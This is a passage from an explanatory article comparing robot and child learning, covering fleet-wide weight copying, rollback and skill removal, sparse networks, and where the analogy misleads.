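| Can another body use what one has learned? | Only by learning it again, with teaching or imitation | Yes, by copying the weights |
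| Can someone undo the learning? | Not on demand | Yes, by restoring saved weights |

The amounts of experience are closer than one might expect. The child's figure assumes 12 waking hours a day, and the robot's is for Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 model. But the child spends those hours in one body, and learns to talk, climb stairs and judge people's moods as well as handle objects. The robot's data came from many machines, and the model had already learned from far more pictures and text than any child will see.

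A robot's wiring stays fixed partly for practical reasons. Knight and colleagues explain that simulation software usually leaves a network's layout unchanged in memory while it runs, and that common machine-learning tools work best with dense connections. Adding and removing connections disrupts both. Their own software avoids this problem, and a sparse network that kept replacing its weakest connections did as well as a full one with about 90 times as many parameters. They tested it on recognising digits and gestures, not on robots.

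In a fleet like AgiBot's, what one robot learns can be copied to the others, so a movement that one robot practises in the morning can affect all the others the same day, and so can a mistake. Children can't copy learning this way, and a child who gets an idea from a sibling still has to learn the behaviour.

Undoing learning is more complicated than the table suggests. A developer who kept an old weight file can restore the old network exactly, but the robot then loses everything useful it has learned since. Removing only one skill is much harder, because many skills may share the same weights. The experiment with blue light came closer to this in mice by marking the recently changed spines while the animals learned. Most robot developers have no such marks, although gradient routing provides something close to them by confining a skill to chosen units during training.

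### Where the comparison misleads

Comparing a robot with a child is most useful for thinking about where structure comes from. The child's inherited structure and the robot's designed structure both limit what experience can do, and early experience can affect what either can learn later. The number of connections is a poor measure of learning in both, because a teenager learns while losing synapses and a robot can learn a new task without gaining a connection.

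Comparing a robot to a child is least useful for explaining what has happened inside a particular robot. If a toddler fails to open a cupboard on Monday but manages it on Friday, the toddler's brain has almost certainly changed. If a robot does the same, its weights may be identical on both days, and it may have succeeded because the handle was easier to see on Friday. An owner who thinks of the robot as a child may also keep showing it how to open the cupboard, even when it has no way to store what it is shown.

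The comparison can also lead people to underestimate a change in a robot. Parents see a child's habits develop over weeks and have time to respond. A robot's weights can be replaced overnight with new ones trained on data from other machines that its owner has never seen.
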